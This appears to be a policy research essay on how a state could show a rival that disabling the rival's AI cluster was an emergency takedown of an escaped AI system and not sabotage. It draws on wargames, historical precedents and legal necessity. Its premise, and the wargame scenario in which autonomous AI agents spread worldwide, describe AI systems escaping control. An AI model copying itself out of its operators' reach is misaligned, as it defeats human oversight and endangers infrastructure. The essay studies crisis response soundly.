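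The scenario created the uncertainty about the attacker, but the players themselves came up with the incompatible responses. All four groups debated who was responsible, though their members had quite different backgrounds. Analysts filled 11 of the 12 places in the third run, while current or former government officials filled all 11 in the fourth. This concern therefore doesn't seem to have depended on who was playing.

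Participants also said they would respond more aggressively if they were unsure whether more attacks would follow. In the retaliation threshold, this uncertainty would raise *L*, the loss from leaving sabotage unanswered. If B's leaders reacted the same way, A could make retaliation less likely by convincing them that it would not attack anything else, even if they still doubted its motive.

Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. Participants wanted to better defend critical infrastructure and military communications, and to isolate data centers that might be compromised. B could take similar steps after a takedown to protect its remaining systems before deciding whether to retaliate.

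A week later in the scenario, the participants learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through systems worldwide. All four groups now wanted international cooperation, including with China, and thought a back channel to Beijing set up in advance would help. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis. These aims could conflict, since Chinese officials might see American preparations to deter them as preparations for an attack.

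All the groups wanted to strike back at the AI agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. If the data center were in China, American officials would be in A's position, with a real emergency to deal with and a rival to convince.

The exercise can't show whether they would succeed, because nobody played China. It also gave participants a confirmed answer that a real government might never get, or might first hear from a rival it didn't trust. Smith and colleagues identify the main themes of the discussions but do not count how many people favored each response, so it is unclear how divided the groups were.

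Participants were also asking who had attacked them, whereas B knows that A did it and is asking why. Some participants wanted a way to tell whether an AI agent's attack was accidental or intentional, which is closer to B's question. But even a perfect answer would explain only how the agent came to attack, not the motives of a government that intervened to stop it.

### Losing teams that attack the leader

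In the game Intelligence Rising, different teams play the United States, China and the AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

The game usually has four teams, two playing governments and two playing companies. Each turn, they choose policies and where to invest in AI research, and they can keep some of these choices secret. They work toward "radically transformative AI", the most advanced technology in the game. A facilitator decides what happens when their plans conflict.

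Teams tended to form national blocs, with American companies siding with Washington and Chinese companies with Beijing. In "quite a few games", the trailing bloc attacked the leader to stop it from reaching the most advanced AI. In one example, China and the Chinese company Tencent discover that Alphabet, Google's parent company, is close to reaching it. They launch a joint cyber operation to halt Alphabet's research or position themselves to steal the technology.

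The possibility of theft suggests strategic sabotage, since a team that only wanted to stop a dangerous system would have little reason to steal it. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues also link some attacks to safety, because a state may use armed force if a rival country's leading companies neglect it. It was more often China that did this, when two American companies were racing each other and cutting back on safety work.

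It is hard to tell what those players were most worried about. The rules include victory conditions for each team and outcomes in which everyone loses. When a team deploys the most advanced AI, the facilitator usually rolls dice to decide whether it is safe, and a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending. Attacking the leader could therefore protect both a team's chance of winning and everyone's chance of surviving.

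The attacker's next move might reveal more about its motive. Suppose each system has an 80 percent chance of being safe. If both blocs deploy one, the chance that both are safe is 64 percent. China could raise the chance of a safe outcome to 80 percent by stopping the American system and deploying its own, but it could do the same by stopping its own project and letting the Americans finish. Concern about safety alone would not explain why China chose to attack, unless it had reason to think its system was safer.

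The games also give some reason to expect that A's claim of an emergency would be disbelieved. Deception was common. Teams publicly condemned unethical behavior while secretly doing similar things, and a company might sign a treaty limiting research and then break it. Rivals often tried to negotiate near the end, but under time pressure they usually failed to find terms that satisfied both states. When they did reach a hasty agreement, one side often broke it, and cyber or military conflict followed in the last few minutes of the game.

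The game itself may have caused some of this late fighting. Players who know the game is about to end have little to fear from retaliation, whereas real governments would have to live with the consequences of a war. Abraham and colleagues describe a similar effect in repeated prisoner's dilemmas: if both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, and so no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the start.

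The race is also partly built into the game, because the designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early. The attacks are better evidence of how people behave, because the rules allowed force but did not require it. However, the facilitators helped design the game, ruled on the players' actions and wrote the study. They completed the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games and do not report how often the losing side attacked.

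The players were also unrepresentative of the people who would make these decisions. Most came from universities, training courses, think tanks and companies, often through networks already interested in AI risk. About half the games took place in Britain and none in China, so the behavior of the "Chinese government" may mostly reflect what Western players expected it to do.

In their acceleration model, Abraham and colleagues assume that only one country develops AGI first, but several teams in Intelligence Rising often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn. If governments expected such ties, they would have less reason to sabotage a rival to secure a lead. But a tie would also mean more systems that could escape, so a real emergency might be more likely.

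### How to test A's claim

None of these studies tests whether a host state would believe a rival that claimed to be responding to an emergency. An exercise could test this with fairly small changes. In a new version of Robot Insurgency, participants could learn that China had disabled an American data center and claimed that an AI system there had escaped. They would estimate the chance that China was telling the truth, then recommend a response.

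The organizers could run the exercise with many groups and change one detail at a time. For example, they could tell only some groups that China had sabotaged American projects before, or give some groups technical evidence of an escape and others only a statement from Beijing. Comparing the groups' answers would show which details made participants less likely to retaliate. A survey of politicians, like the one Yarhi-Milo and colleagues conducted with members of the Knesset, could test the same details on more people, but without the pressure of having to decide quickly as a group.

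The answers would also replace some of the invented numbers in the retaliation calculation. Suppose groups that saw only the statement thought there was a 30 percent chance that China was telling the truth, and similar groups that also saw the technical evidence put the chance at 50 percent. The odds would have risen from about 0.43 to 1.0, which would mean participants treated the evidence as roughly 2.3 times as likely in a genuine emergency as in sabotage. They might be wrong, since a capable saboteur could forge the evidence, but A would still learn how much its evidence was likely to affect B's decision.

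## How have states told emergency action from attack in the past?

No government has disabled an AI system in another country and justified it as an emergency measure. But governments have destroyed or altered foreign property to stop an accident from getting worse, and they have bombed and sabotaged rivals' nuclear programs before those programs produced a weapon. The affected countries reacted very differently to the two kinds of action.

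### The bombing of the Torrey Canyon

On 18 March 1967, the supertanker Torrey Canyon ran aground on a reef about 15 miles west of Land's End, in Cornwall, and began leaking crude oil. The ship flew the Liberian flag and was carrying oil for BP. The reef lay outside British territorial waters, so Britain had no obvious right to destroy the ship.

The British government waited ten days before bombing the tanker. During that time, a Dutch salvage company tried to refloat it, and one of the salvage team died in an explosion on board. After the hull broke apart and the salvage attempt failed, navy and air force planes bombed the wreck over three days to burn off the remaining oil. Ministers offered no legal argument for the bombing. They said that the danger was extreme and that everything else had failed.

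Liberia could check nearly all of this. The ship had been stuck in plain view since the accident, and its oil was washing up on Cornish beaches. Journalists could watch the raids, including the bombs that missed. A government looking for an excuse to destroy the ship would also have had little reason to let salvors try to save it first.

No government protested. Britain and France brought legal claims against the owners for the cost of the pollution and settled for £3 million in 1969.

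### The 1969 convention

In November 1969, governments adopted a treaty that gave coastal states a right to do roughly what Britain had done. It entered into force in 1975. According to *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas*, a summary by the UN's shipping agency, the IMO, a coastal state may take only necessary action and must first consult the flag state, the owners of the ship or cargo and, where circumstances permit, independent experts.

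Several of the terms would make it harder to use an oil spill as a pretext.

| What the convention requires | How it limits a pretext |
|---|---|
| A "maritime casualty" has happened | Other states can check whether there was an accident |
| The danger to the coast is grave and imminent, and major harm is likely | A ship that might leak one day does not qualify |
| The coastal state consults the flag state first, except in extreme urgency | The flag state can offer another solution |
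| The measures are proportionate and stop once they have worked | Any further damage needs another explanation |
| The coastal state pays for damage beyond what was reasonably necessary | Excessive force becomes expensive |
| Unresolved disputes go to conciliation and then arbitration | The coastal state is not the only judge of its own conduct |

Telling emergency action from attack depends largely on the first requirement, that there has been a maritime casualty. The definition of a casualty in LegaCarta's *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas* begins with collisions, strandings and other incidents of navigation. People on another ship or on the shore can usually see these physical events. An AI system copying itself to another network would be much harder to confirm from outside.

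The exception for urgency is a weak point, because A would almost certainly claim that it had no time to consult B. But the convention still requires a state that uses the exception to notify the others without delay, so A would have to explain itself soon after acting.

The treaty also leaves out the cases most likely to divide rivals. It applies on the high seas, which belong to no state, whereas B's cluster is on B's territory. A confidential memorandum, *The International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Sea*, notes that the treaty excludes warships and government ships on non-commercial service. Governments were willing to let a foreign state destroy a private tanker but not one of their warships. A military AI project would be closer to a warship than to a tanker, and a commercial cluster that also did government work would be somewhere between the two.

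### Deleting Retadup

In 2019, French police removed malicious software called Retadup from hundreds of thousands of computers, most of them outside France. It had spread mainly in Latin America. Criminals used the infected machines to mine cryptocurrency and sometimes to install ransomware or steal passwords. The Czech security company Avast found a flaw in the way the machines received their instructions. It also found that much of the infrastructure controlling the machines was in France, and reported this to the Gendarmerie's cybercrime unit.

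In July, with a prosecutor's approval, the unit replaced the criminals' server with one of its own. Whenever an infected computer requested instructions, the new server sent a reply that made Retadup delete itself. The FBI helped by taking down related servers in the United States. By the time the Gendarmerie and Avast announced the operation in late August, it had cleaned more than 850,000 machines.

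They had a good reason to keep quiet until then. If the criminals had noticed, they could have used whatever control they had left to send the machines something worse. State A might keep quiet about an escaped AI system for the same reason.

The governments of the affected countries could therefore see very little during the operation. Most owners probably didn't know that their computers were infected, let alone that French police had sent the machines a command. The evidence came afterwards, when Avast published a technical account of the malware and how the police had removed it. Other security researchers could study copies of Retadup themselves and challenge the account.

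No government seems to have protested publicly, although France's own view of the law might have given them grounds to. In September 2019, the French armed forces ministry published a statement on international law in cyberspace, which said that effects a foreign state produces on French territory by digital means may breach French sovereignty. A command from a French server that deletes software on a computer in Lima likewise produces an effect in Peru. Peru's government may have been unaware of the problem or glad to be rid of the malware, so its silence doesn't show that it thought the deletion was lawful.

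### Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. Israel announced the attack the next day. It said Iraq intended to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons, and that Israel had to strike before the reactor started operating because a later attack could spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

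This explained the timing but didn't show that there was an emergency. The reactor was not yet running, and Iraq was years from having a bomb. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors had not reported a violation. An Israeli election was three weeks away, so critics could suspect a domestic motive. Prime Minister Menachem Begin added that Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction, a standing threat of further attacks much like MAIM's.

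When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not retaliate militarily at the time. It went to the UN Security Council, which unanimously condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and said Iraq was entitled to redress, but imposed no sanctions. The United States voted for the resolution and held up a delivery of fighter jets to Israel.

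Scholars still dispute whether Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor worked. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq's nuclear program had been drifting before the attack, that Osirak was poorly suited to making weapons material, and that the attack persuaded Saddam Hussein to begin a determined and secret weapons program. Inspectors learned how far that program had gone only after the 1991 Gulf War. Defenders of the strike reply that Iraq had lost its reactor and still had no bomb when the war began ten years later.

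Both sides could be partly right, since the strike removed a visible facility and may have strengthened a hidden effort. If B likewise reacted to a takedown by moving its best AI work to secret sites, other countries would find it harder to notice the next escape and to persuade B that they had seen one.

### Stuxnet

The attackers who used Stuxnet against Iran gave no reason. The worm made centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant fail while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iranian engineers replaced damaged centrifuges for months, apparently without knowing why the machines kept breaking.

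Researchers outside Iran identified the Stuxnet worm in 2010, after it had spread to tens of thousands of computers, and had to work out its purpose from its code. That November, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that malicious software had caused problems for some centrifuges. Journalists later traced the operation to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it. American officials blamed Iranian hackers for attacks on American banks that began in 2011, and many analysts saw these as a response to Stuxnet.

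The Retadup cleanup and Stuxnet both ran commands on computers in many countries without the owners' permission. But the French police who ran the Retadup cleanup identified themselves and explained their reasons within two months. The cleanup also visibly helped the victims, who got their computers back. Stuxnet broke Iran's centrifuges and brought it no benefit, so an innocent explanation would have been hard to believe even if the attackers had offered one.

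### The 2025 strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites openly on 13 June 2025. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran could build a nuclear weapon within a year, perhaps within months. On 22 June, American bombers struck three nuclear sites, including the underground enrichment plant at Fordow.

The evidence of danger was stronger than in 1981. Iran had enriched uranium close to weapons grade, and the day before Israel's first attack, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had declared Iran in breach of its obligations. But American intelligence had assessed in March that Iran was not building a weapon, and American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days after the first attack. Israel also killed senior military commanders, which made its operation look like more than an attempt to stop a bomb.

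Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, but its response to the United States was much milder. It gave warning before attacking an American air base in Qatar, nobody was killed, and a ceasefire followed the next day. Iran had not accepted the American explanation, but its leaders seem to have wanted to answer the strikes without starting a larger war. If B held back after a takedown, it might likewise remain convinced that A had attacked its AI program, and look for a quieter way to retaliate.

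The 2025 strikes on Iran settled the dispute over its nuclear program for only about eight months. Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, and inspectors lost track of its most highly enriched uranium. Iran also rebuilt, and American intelligence officials said it had stepped up work on its stock of ballistic missiles, according to Al Bawaba's *Covert US operation targets Iranian military supply line from China*. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), from Russian state media, gives Iran's alleged development of a nuclear program as the reason for the US and Israeli attack. Iran says the program is peaceful.

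### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Amazon confirmed that, early in the 2026 war, drones directly hit two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and another drone landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The Associated Press reported the confirmation in Chan's *Iran’s revenge* (2026), as did Bloomberg in *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The first drones hit on 1 March, the day after the war began, though The Intercept dates the first strikes two days later.

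Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had chosen the Bahrain site because Amazon hosts American military work there. Amazon declined to comment on that claim. *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* quotes a message from Iran's Fars news agency that gave a slightly different aim, which was to identify the part such sites play in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. The strikes were neither an emergency takedown nor an attempt to hold back a rival's AI.

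In July, Iran gave another reason for attacking a data center. Sputnik reports that the Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked an Amazon site in Bahrain in response to American strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) adds that Iran said it had used cruise missiles. This justification did not depend on what the data center's computers were doing.

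The host governments easily recognized an act of war. Iran was firing drones and missiles at several Gulf states in retaliation for the strikes that killed its supreme leader (Tuoi Tre News, *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, 2026). But if A disabled a cluster in peacetime, B's officials would compare the operation with these attacks, the only recent precedent.

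The strikes also did more lasting damage than the first reports suggested. They put two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region out of service and disrupted banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing app. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that six months later, Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of those zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. A missile strike on B's cluster could destroy the logs showing that an AI system had escaped, which would be some of the best evidence for A's explanation of the strike.

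### A sincere false alarm

A state can also be honest about its reasons and still be wrong. In the closest example so far, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in spring 2026 based on a false intelligence report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

Menon (2026), in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*, gives a fuller account based on CNN's reporting. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying material linked to a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which went out through normal military channels.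 Readers had no obvious sign of how weak the report's main claim was.

Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two others said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials stopped the operation shortly before it was due to begin, after they looked at the intelligence more closely and discovered that AI had helped produce it. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* quotes one source as saying the intelligence report had "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

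The claim was easy to believe because it resembled real events. A few months earlier, American special forces had boarded a ship carrying cargo from China to Iran and seized military-related goods, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Ward's *Did US forces raid ship headed to Iran from China*. Officers who knew about that raid had less reason to question a claim about a second shipment. Similarly, a government that had already dealt with an escaped AI system might be too quick to believe a report of another.

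China would have had its own reasons to doubt the American explanation. In April 2026, US forces seized an Iranian-flagged ship in the Gulf of Oman, and President Trump said it contained "a gift from China". AFP's *China denies US-detained ship in Middle East contained 'gift' for Iran* (2026) reports that Beijing denied this twice. If Americans had then boarded a Chinese ship because they sincerely believed it carried nuclear components, and found none, Chinese officials could easily have concluded that Washington had made up the story.

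Britain was unlikely to make this kind of mistake in 1967 because its evidence was a ship on a reef. A's evidence of an escape would be more like the report on the Chinese cargo, in that analysts would be drawing conclusions from intercepts and partial data, perhaps with an AI system's help. Officials caught the error in 2026 by asking how the report had been made. If an AI system seemed to be spreading by the hour, A's leaders might feel they had no time to ask how their own evidence had been produced.

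### How much did the absence of rivalry matter?

The table compares the emergency cases with the three attacks on nuclear programs.

| Case | Could outsiders confirm the danger? | What the acting state gained over a rival | How the affected side responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torrey Canyon | Yes, before Britain acted | Nothing | No protest |
| Retadup | Yes, mostly afterwards | Nothing obvious | No known public protest |
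| Osirak | No, the reactor was not running | Iraq lost a possible source of weapons material | Complaint to the UN, then a secret weapons program |
| Stuxnet | No, the attackers hid the operation | A delay to Iran's enrichment | Repairs, and probably cyberattacks later |
| 2025 strikes | In part, but not how close a bomb was | Serious damage to Iran's nuclear program | Missiles, and an end to cooperation with inspectors |

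In the emergency cases, people could check the danger, and the acting state had no plausible hidden gain. The people in charge of the tanker Torrey Canyon had visibly lost control of it, and the owners of the computers infected with Retadup had never controlled the malware. Nobody wanted the broken wreck or the malware, which was harming the machines it ran on, so even a suspicious government would have lost little by not responding. B's cluster, by contrast, might be worth tens of billions of dollars and be central to its plans for the next decade.

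But Liberia had no quarrel with Britain, and Peru had none with France, so we can infer less about the evidence from their restraint than it might seem. Suppose Liberia began 95 percent sure that Britain was responding to an emergency and, like B in the earlier example, would retaliate only if that figure fell below 60 percent. It would then have held back even after seeing evidence 12 times as likely in an attack as in an emergency. A rival that started at 30 percent, as B did, would hold back only if the evidence favored an emergency. Liberia could have stayed silent after seeing either kind of evidence, so its silence can't show whether Britain's evidence would have persuaded a rival.

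Other countries' reactions offer a rough way to tell whether states accept a claim of emergency because the danger is visible or because they are on good terms with the state that acted. The United States was on good terms with Israel in 1981 but still voted to condemn its attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor, so friendship did not make the claim of danger acceptable. When Britain bombed the wrecked oil tanker Torrey Canyon in 1967, the Soviet Union was its adversary and could have used the bombing as propaganda, but did not protest. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was the target, and both had other interests to consider, but their behavior suggests that visible danger mattered separately from good relations.

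The importance of rivalry probably differs between the two emergency cases. If the Torrey Canyon had been a Soviet merchant ship, Moscow would have been angrier and might have demanded compensation, but its officials would have seen the same wreck and oil on the beaches. Bombing the ship would also have done little to weaken the Soviet fleet, because the ship was already lost.

The Retadup takedown would have raised suspicion between rivals. If Chinese police had sent a command to hundreds of thousands of American computers and announced it eight weeks later, American officials would have wanted to know what else the server had done, and a published analysis of the malware could not have fully answered that question. The calm over Retadup therefore depended much more on the absence of rivalry than the calm over the tanker did. Taking down an escaped AI system would usually be more like the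 Retadup case, because most of the evidence would be inside computers that one side owned and the other had entered without permission.

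## Which features of the act could the target trust?

B can't observe A's motive, so it has to look for features of the operation that would disadvantage a saboteur more than an emergency responder. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* used experiments to test the two types of costly signal that Fearon describes and two others, and found that each could make a state more credible when the cost was high.

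### A narrow target and reversible effects

An emergency responder that hits only one cluster risks missing a copy of the system. A saboteur that does the same gives up the chance to damage the rest of B's program, but that may be a small loss if the cluster was its main target. It can then claim that it showed restraint by leaving everything else alone.

B can learn more from targets that suit only one motive. Delaney lists assassinating leading AI researchers as one way a state might hold back a rival. Killing researchers would not stop a system that had already escaped, and might remove the people best able to stop it. The example escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* includes stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. An emergency responder might want a copy to study, but B would have reason to doubt that motive if A's own companies later released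 something similar. Evidence of either act would count heavily against A, but a lack of such evidence would help A only a little, because a saboteur can easily do without both.

A could also disable copies of the system in its own country or an ally's. Those copies would not affect B's lead, so a saboteur would disable them only to support a false story. To fake this, the saboteur would first have to steal B's model and install it somewhere, and each extra step would give investigators another chance to catch the saboteur.

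An attack with only reversible effects, such as a power cut that leaves the chips intact, would give a saboteur little of the delay it wanted. A few weeks might still be enough if A's own project was about to finish. An emergency responder can't make everything reversible. Gruetzemacher's response plan requires removing the escaped system before anyone restores service, so A might have to erase B's most advanced model for good. A could at most leave the hardware and the rest of B's data intact.

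B would need time to confirm that the damage was reversible. Delaney notes that an attacker could hide malicious code in a rival's training runs, or just claim to have, and that the rival might then be unable to trust its own models. A saboteur could restore power to the cluster the next day and still leave B unsure whether its models had been tampered with.

### Acknowledgement, evidence and outside investigators

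If A openly acknowledges the operation, it gives B someone to retaliate against and admits to an act that B will call illegal. A covert saboteur would lose its main protection by doing this. But a state that follows MAIM may want B to know who attacked, just as Israel announced its attack on Osirak the next day. So acknowledgement can't distinguish an emergency takedown from sabotage meant as an open warning. Silence is stronger evidence, because if A says nothing until B's investigators identify it, B has good reason to doubt any emergency A describes afterwards.

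Technical evidence is most useful when B can compare it with records that A doesn't control. If A sends only its analysts' conclusions, B has to trust the analysts. But if A tells B which outside machines the system had copied itself to, and when, B's engineers can examine those machines and check the times against their own logs. Sharing these details exposes a genuine responder's sources and the weaknesses it had been using in B's network, which B will now fix. A saboteur would lose the same access and would also have to invent a story detailed enough for B to disprove.

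A saboteur that had already been inside B's network might know what the logs contained or have altered them. Records held by a cloud company in a neutral country would be harder to forge. If A shared its evidence within hours, a hastily invented excuse would be less likely, but A could have prepared a forgery months earlier.

Outside investigators would need to examine both A's operation and B's cluster. A can open its own records, but only B can let investigators into the cluster, and it may not want foreigners to study its best AI. The procedure for inspecting suspected sites in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), could serve as a model. Under that procedure, the inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection both approve the inspectors, who report only what is relevant to the treaty.

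A genuine responder and a saboteur would both risk revealing their cyber tools to an investigating team, but the saboteur would also risk the team finding proof that it had lied. The saboteur's best way to fake cooperation would be to accept an investigation in principle and then argue for months about who could take part and what they could see.

### Help with recovery

A could pay for the damage, lend B computing power or help restore the services that ran on the cluster. Money is the easiest help for B to accept, but a saboteur could afford it too. A government that thinks it is competing for global dominance might consider tens of billions of dollars a low price for disabling its rival's best cluster. A saboteur would be less willing to lend B an equally powerful cluster, because that would undo the setback.

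A genuine responder might also hesitate to lend B hardware. If B's engineers had just lost control of one system, A would not want to give them the means to build another. A could reserve the hardware for hospitals, banks and other ordinary users, but B's AI program would still be down.

Practical help is also easy to abuse. Technicians from A would gain access to B's networks, and B couldn't be sure that equipment from A was safe. B might therefore refuse, and a saboteur that expected a refusal could make a generous offer without expecting to have to deliver on it.

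### Restraint in A's own program

If A pauses its own comparable AI systems while B recovers, it gives up the lead that a saboteur might have wanted. Suppose A and B are level and the takedown sets B back ten months. A will be ten months ahead if it carries on, and eight months ahead if it pauses for two. If it pauses for all ten, they will be level again, and a saboteur that wanted a lead would have risked a war without gaining one.

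Racing ahead after an attack would invite escalation, as Delaney warns in the case of China and the United States. Delaney thinks a China worried enough about superintelligence to attack would probably also be willing to limit its own AI development in exchange for an American slowdown. But if A pauses only on condition that B slows down, B may conclude that A disabled the cluster to gain a bargaining position, so an unconditional pause would be more convincing.

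Expecting to pause would also affect whether A acts at all. In the earlier example, the value A placed on weakening B lowered its threshold for acting from a 20 percent chance of an escape to 5 percent. If A knows it will have to give up that gain, the threshold returns to 20 percent. But a pause would also let other countries catch up. If that raises the operation's downside for A by half, the threshold rises to 30 percent. A would then not act on a 25 percent chance of an escape, even though without the pause that chance would have justified a takedown on safety grounds alone.

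How much B learns from a pause depends on what a saboteur in A's position would have wanted.

| Possible saboteur | What it would lose by pausing | How much a pause tells B |
|---|---|---|
| A close competitor that wants to lead | The lead it attacked to gain | A great deal |
| A state that is behind and fears B's dominance | Progress it may gladly give up if B is stopped too | Little |
| A state with no serious AI program | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
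| A state that already has AGI and wants a monopoly | Further progress, but not the monopoly | Little, unless it also stops using the AGI |

A state that feared B's dominance could sabotage B's AI program, sincerely pause its own and be content with the result, even though no AI system had escaped. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage AI projects because it can't otherwise compete in AI, and for the same reason it would have little to pause.

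Self-restraint is therefore the strongest sign only when A is close enough to B to gain a lead from the attack. In some other cases, help with recovery is a useful sign. A state that attacked because it feared B's dominance might willingly stop its own work, but it would not want to lend B the computing power to resume. Whether a saboteur wanted a lead or feared B's dominance, doing both would work against its aim.

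A saboteur could also fake a pause by moving its research elsewhere. The draft treaty's notes measure data centers in H100-equivalents, a unit based on an advanced Nvidia chip. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and intelligence services could probably find sites a tenth of that size. B could therefore check fairly quickly whether A's largest clusters were idle. B would find it much harder to rule out a secret project on undeclared chips, and A's researchers could keep improving their algorithms on small machines. A might also have just finished a training run, in which case it would lose very little by pausing.

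B also could not be sure that the pause would last. The pause resembles what Quek calls an installment cost, because A bears it gradually after sending the signal. B can see each month whether A is still pausing, but A could stop after the second month. Delaney similarly doubts any promise the United States might make not to use a decisive advantage against China, because international pressure would no longer hold it to that promise once it had the advantage.

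### How the signs add up

B initially estimates a probability *q* of 0.3 that the takedown was genuine, and it retaliates if *q* stays below 0.6. Suppose the target is narrow in 80 percent of genuine takedowns and 40 percent of sabotage attacks (these percentages are invented). A narrow target is then twice as likely in a genuine emergency, so seeing one doubles B's odds from 0.43 to 0.86. That raises *q* to about 0.46, which is still below 0.6, so B retaliates.

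Suppose the effects are also reversible in 80 percent of takedowns and 40 percent of sabotage attacks. If the two signs are independent, both appear in 64 percent of takedowns (0.8 × 0.8) and 16 percent of sabotage attacks (0.4 × 0.4). Seeing both is therefore four times as likely in an emergency takedown as in a sabotage attack, which raises *q* to about 0.63, and B holds back.

However, the signs are probably not independent, because a precise cyber tool could produce both. Suppose that among acts with a narrow target, 90 percent of takedowns and 75 percent of sabotage attacks also have reversible effects. Both signs then appear in 72 percent of takedowns (0.8 × 0.9) and 30 percent of sabotage attacks (0.4 × 0.75). Together they are 2.4 times as likely in a takedown as in sabotage, and *q* rises only to about 0.51. If B treated the signs as independent, it would hold back on evidence that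 was too weak.

| What B sees | How many times likelier in a genuine emergency | *q* | B's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | 2 | 0.46 | Retaliates |
| Two independent signs | 4 | 0.63 | Holds back |
| Two overlapping signs | 2.4 | 0.51 | Retaliates |
| One sign, with an independent one missing | 0.67 | 0.22 | Retaliates |

The last row shows that lacking one sign can hurt A more than showing another helps it. If 80 percent of genuine responders show a sign, 20 percent lack it, compared with 60 percent of saboteurs. Its absence is therefore three times as likely in sabotage, which more than cancels the benefit of the sign A did show.

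B would learn more from signs with different causes. A's choice of cyber tool might explain both the narrow target and the reversible effects, but it would not explain why A had paused its own AI program.

If B published the signs it trusted, saboteurs would start to imitate the ones that were easy to fake. Suppose the share of sabotage attacks with a narrow target rose from 40 to 70 percent. A narrow target would then be only 1.14 times as likely in a genuine emergency as in sabotage, and seeing one would raise *q* from 0.30 to just 0.33. A long pause in A's own program would keep more of its value as evidence, because a pause would set back a saboteur that wanted a lead just as much, even if it knew B was looking for one.

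### Signs that arrive too late

B will know within minutes that its cluster is down and may have A's statement within hours. Checking A's evidence could take days, and an outside investigation could take months. B might have to decide whether to retaliate long before it knows whether A will help with recovery or keep its own program paused.

Suppose B has seen one sign, so *q* is 0.46, and has to wait a week to find out whether a second, independent sign will appear. As before, B loses 60 if it leaves sabotage unanswered and 40 if it retaliates against a genuine takedown. Its expected loss is about 18.5 if it retaliates at once. Waiting, and then retaliating only if the second sign doesn't appear, lowers the expected loss to about 16.6. B should therefore wait only if the delay itself adds a loss of less than 2. The added loss could easily be larger if B's leaders fear another attack that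 week.

A stronger sign would justify a longer wait. If 70 percent of genuine responders paused their own programs within the week but only 10 percent of saboteurs did, waiting would reduce B's expected loss to about 8.8, and B could accept a further loss of almost 10 from the delay itself. But B's leaders would have to know that such a sign might be coming.

A can give some of the signs earlier. It could pause its own largest systems a few hours before disabling B's and send technical evidence with its first message. Other signs would depend on arrangements made before the crisis.

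### The plea of necessity

A can also give its legal justification in its first statement, so B may hear the justification before seeing most of the other evidence. International law generally forbids A from shutting down computers in B without B's consent. Necessity is the plea that best fits an emergency takedown. A state pleading necessity argues that breaking an obligation was the only way to avert a disaster.

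The standard version is Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. A would have to meet six conditions:

- A was protecting an essential interest. States have cited the environment and the safety of civilians, so protecting hospitals or the power supply from an escaped AI system would probably qualify.
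- The danger was grave and imminent. A doesn't have to be certain about what would have happened, but the evidence reasonably available at the time must clearly establish the danger.
- The operation was the only way to protect that interest. If A had a lawful alternative, the plea fails, even if the alternative was more expensive or less convenient.
- The operation did not seriously impair an essential interest of B or of the international community. B could argue that its largest cluster was such an interest.
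- A did not contribute substantially to the situation. If A's earlier sabotage had damaged the monitoring that would have caught the escape, A would probably lose the plea.
- The obligation that A broke does not itself exclude necessity, as some treaties do.

Necessity also can't excuse breaking the most basic rules of international law, such as the ban on aggression. Schaller (2017) concludes in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* that necessity therefore gives states no separate right to use military force. On this view, A could plead necessity for some cyber operations but not for a missile strike.

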